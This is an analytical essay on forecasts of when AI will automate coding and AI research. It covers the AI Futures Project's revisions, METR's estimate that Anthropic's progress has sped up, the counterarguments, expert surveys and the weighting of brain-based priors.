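The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes its timelines with their inputs and revises them every few months, so outsiders can see which evidence changed them. In 2025 it used METR's time horizons to forecast when coding would be automated. In August 2026 it added two indicators closer to real work, the speed-up programmers get from AI and the revenue of AI companies. In November it moved its dates to 2027, mainly because of an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models.

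### AI 2027 and its grades

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a future in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and by the end of that year becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later because they gave some probability to much later dates.

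In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the project's 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the project had published, which contained an error.

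The scenario's 2027 began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the events of that year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030. By July 2026 they had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%. Changing the averaging method has at least as large an effect, since the February data already gave 75% if every prediction was weighted equally instead of every category.

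### From time horizons to uplift and revenue

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced the project's current model, which forecasts when an "Automated Coder" could replace a company's whole coding staff. The first version extended METR's trend to the time horizon the forecaster thought such an AI would have, then adjusted the trend. Growth in the horizon slows if compute or staff become harder to add. It speeds up as AI takes over research, and also if each doubling is easier than the last. The project expects doublings to get easier because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

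With typical settings, the model gave 2032, while its predecessor gave 2027 or 2028 for a similar milestone. The later date came mainly from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) thought time horizons had a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. They also described the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

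Uplift is 1 when AI gives no help, so uplift minus 1 measures what AI contributes. The simplest version of their method assumes that this contribution doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19:

log(19) / log(2) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

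That gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today of 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed | September 2028 |

Today's uplift makes the most difference, and the evidence on it conflicts. The lower value, 1.2, is near the top of what METR (2026) measured in its follow-up trial with programmers, though that trial probably understated the effect. The higher value is the average in Anthropic's April 2026 staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how the company framed them.

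In a broader survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. The typical answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. AI's contribution therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, but respondents expected the next doubling to take about 20 months. Their answer for 2025 may be too high, since the programmers in METR's first trial that year overestimated how much AI helped them.

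Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used code output instead of opinions to estimate researchers' uplift. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If each line is as good and as concise as before, uplift is above 2 in every economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues disagree, and it is easy to doubt that the code is as concise when an AI writes most of it.

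Revenue is a useful measure because customers pay for work they find useful, whatever the benchmarks show. In December 2025 the leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold so far in 2026. With eightfold growth from the same starting point, it would reach $100 trillion in early 2030. But no industry has grown to that size, and revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing capacity companies can sell. It is also likely to lag behind ability, because customers can't buy a model until a company releases it.

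Kokotajlo's three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the inputs to all three, and the project acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced such choices. The forecasters' median dates for an Automated Coder spanned more than two years: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland.

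### METR's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the estimate that changed these forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

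The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with otherwise unchanged growth, but the unreleased internal models don't fit that pattern.

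Epoch AI's public scores give a rough check. Between January and November, the top score rose at about 24 points a year, one and a half times the rate Cotra had measured in January. A single high score at the end of the period accounts for much of the difference.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors contributed more in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

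Outsiders can't check the 80%, because METR had to leave out most of its key evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclosed which findings depended on redacted material. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

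### How the forecast moved to 2027

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's two central figures and concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Assigning AI 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale gives this number, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% in even the most aggressive of the project's forecasts. By this measure, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in February AI's contribution to research had been one of the measures behind it.

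The new forecast is for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. He and his coauthors now all think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
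|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research skill | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Existing model, keeping only runs with a 1.7× speed-up now | February 2027 |

The last method simulates many possible futures and discards those that don't match METR's estimate. Its median becomes later if the simulated futures must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May. The other four methods are closer to plain extrapolation. They rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement shows little about whether that company is typical.

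A forecaster who really believed the 4% should have been more reluctant to move to 2027. Odds of 4 to 96 become even only if the new evidence is 24 times as likely when the speed-up is that large as when it is smaller. An estimate that could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 is hardly that strong as evidence on its own. But the project never fully trusted its model, and it also cites other evidence for the move. It looked for faults in the model and could not settle on one. The assumption most directly in question is that AI would speed up research only modestly before automating coding, which had led the project to choose later dates in its 2025 revision.

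### Could AI have caused the acceleration?

If AI is doubling the pace of AI progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Researchers improve algorithms, but progress also comes from training compute, which AI has not sped up. From 2020 to 2025, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, with physical compute providing 3.6-fold and algorithms 3-fold. Twice that pace on a logarithmic scale is 10.7², or about 114-fold a year. If physical compute still provides 3.6-fold, algorithms have to provide 32-fold, which is about three times their former pace on the same scale.

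Algorithmic research needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Cotra uses 2 to 3 for the speed-up in algorithms, so the labour uplift must be 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 12 in informal polls.

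Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers implausible, although he had first endorsed METR's findings. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. This fits a rule that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, since a team one forty-ninth the size would produce a seventh as much. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 40% of their headcount to use current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that implies an uplift of only 1.3 times.

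The OpenAI figure helps correct polls that ask people to name a multiple, but it understates the total uplift. The answers measure only what newer models have added over GPT-5.2, which was already capable. The respondents also work at another company.

Tadepalli's stronger objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. A company has good reason to give its researchers more experiment compute as they become more productive. In one model he cites, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without further help from AI. He expects extra experiment compute to have mattered about as much as AI did.

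If he is right, AI's share is well below 80%, and there is less reason to expect each improvement to speed up the next. The plain extrapolation would be less affected because it assumes no further acceleration. It predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 if growth continues at its recent pace, but that pace will be harder to sustain if it depends on a growing budget for experiments.

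### Forecasts with later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives very different dates. In April and May, the institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047, assuming that this happens this century.

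| Forecaster | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | AI replaces a leading company's programmers | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI replaces the best AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Institute's experts | AI beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
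| Institute's superforecasters | Same as the experts | 2047, if this century |

Different definitions explain part of the gap. An AI could replace AI researchers and still fail at teaching or negotiation, and a milestone that covers every occupation is reached only when AI can do the last one. But the milestone in the third row is about as broad as the panel's question and requires more skill. The AI Futures Project gives it roughly even odds within 14 months, so the two groups also disagree about how soon AI will have these abilities.

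The forecasts disagree mostly about what follows the automation of AI research. In the project's model, better AI research also leads to expert ability in other fields. Tadepalli points out that people with long timelines expect a shortage of data outside AI research to slow this step, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about that. The panel also answered half a year before METR's estimate came out, so the panel's dates may have changed since. By Todd's scoring, superforecasters have recently been too cautious.

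Politics adds further uncertainty. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace in September. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that AI forecasters have predicted technology much better than politics. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the years up to 2026 mostly held up on technical questions but mostly failed on political and cultural ones. Predicting when such AI will actually exist therefore also requires forecasting government and company decisions.

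Some researchers expect later dates because they think current methods lack something that brains have. Byrnes, for example, thinks AI will need the brain's learning algorithm. Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most such claims because deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another, but in 2025 he took two of them seriously. These concern people's ability to keep learning throughout their lives and to learn from far less data than AI models do. He thought AI might have come only a small part of the way to human ability in both, but that it might close the gap within a few years. Neither uplift nor revenue measures that gap directly, and both could keep rising until the missing ability began to hold research back.

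### The weight of brain-based evidence

The AI Futures Model does not directly use the brain's computing power. Its developers decided in 2025 that benchmark trends were better evidence of how much effective compute AGI needs, even though they thought brain-based forecasts had a surprisingly good record. Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model, whose forecast is 2034, still use the brain to set that requirement.

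Read as a rough upper limit, as Karnofsky suggested, a brain-based date adds little to forecasts for 2027. It can still serve as a prior for someone who distrusts recent trends. Such a person can give a brain-based distribution some weight, w, and combine the probabilities for each year:

combined chance = (1 − w) × trend-based chance + w × brain-based chance

For the trend-based part, take Halstead's August forecast of an Automated Coder, which gives a 10% chance by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. For the brain-based part, take Cotra's 2020 forecast of 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, starting from zero in January 2027. Straight lines fill in the years between. With a weight of 30% on the brain, the chance by January 2030 is

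0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 7.5% ≈ 44%

The last column below replaces Cotra's dates with the years when effective compute, growing 10.7-fold a year, would reach the median of each of her anchors. It keeps her weights but drops the lifetime anchor, whose date has passed.

| Weight on the brain | Chance by January 2030, Cotra's 2020 dates | Median, Cotra's 2020 dates | Median, corrected growth |
|---|---|---|---|
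| 0% | 60% | January 2029 | January 2029 |
| 10% | 55% | June 2029 | April 2029 |
| 20% | 50% | February 2030 | September 2029 |
| 30% | 44% | August 2031 | April 2030 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 30% delays the median by 31 months with Cotra's original dates, but by 15 months with the corrected growth rate. About half of the longer delay therefore comes from outdated assumptions about compute and algorithms. Both delays are probably too large, because Cotra was forecasting AI that transforms the economy, which should arrive later than an Automated Coder. Averaging the two medians instead of the probabilities would have given about 2036, because the full distance to the 2052 median would then affect the result.

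The delay also depends on how confident the trend-based forecaster is. Kokotajlo's August forecast for an Automated Coder has a median of November 2027 and gives a 90% chance by April 2030. Giving 30% weight to Cotra's original dates delays his median by 14 months, less than half the delay to Halstead's, because his forecast covers a much narrower range of years.
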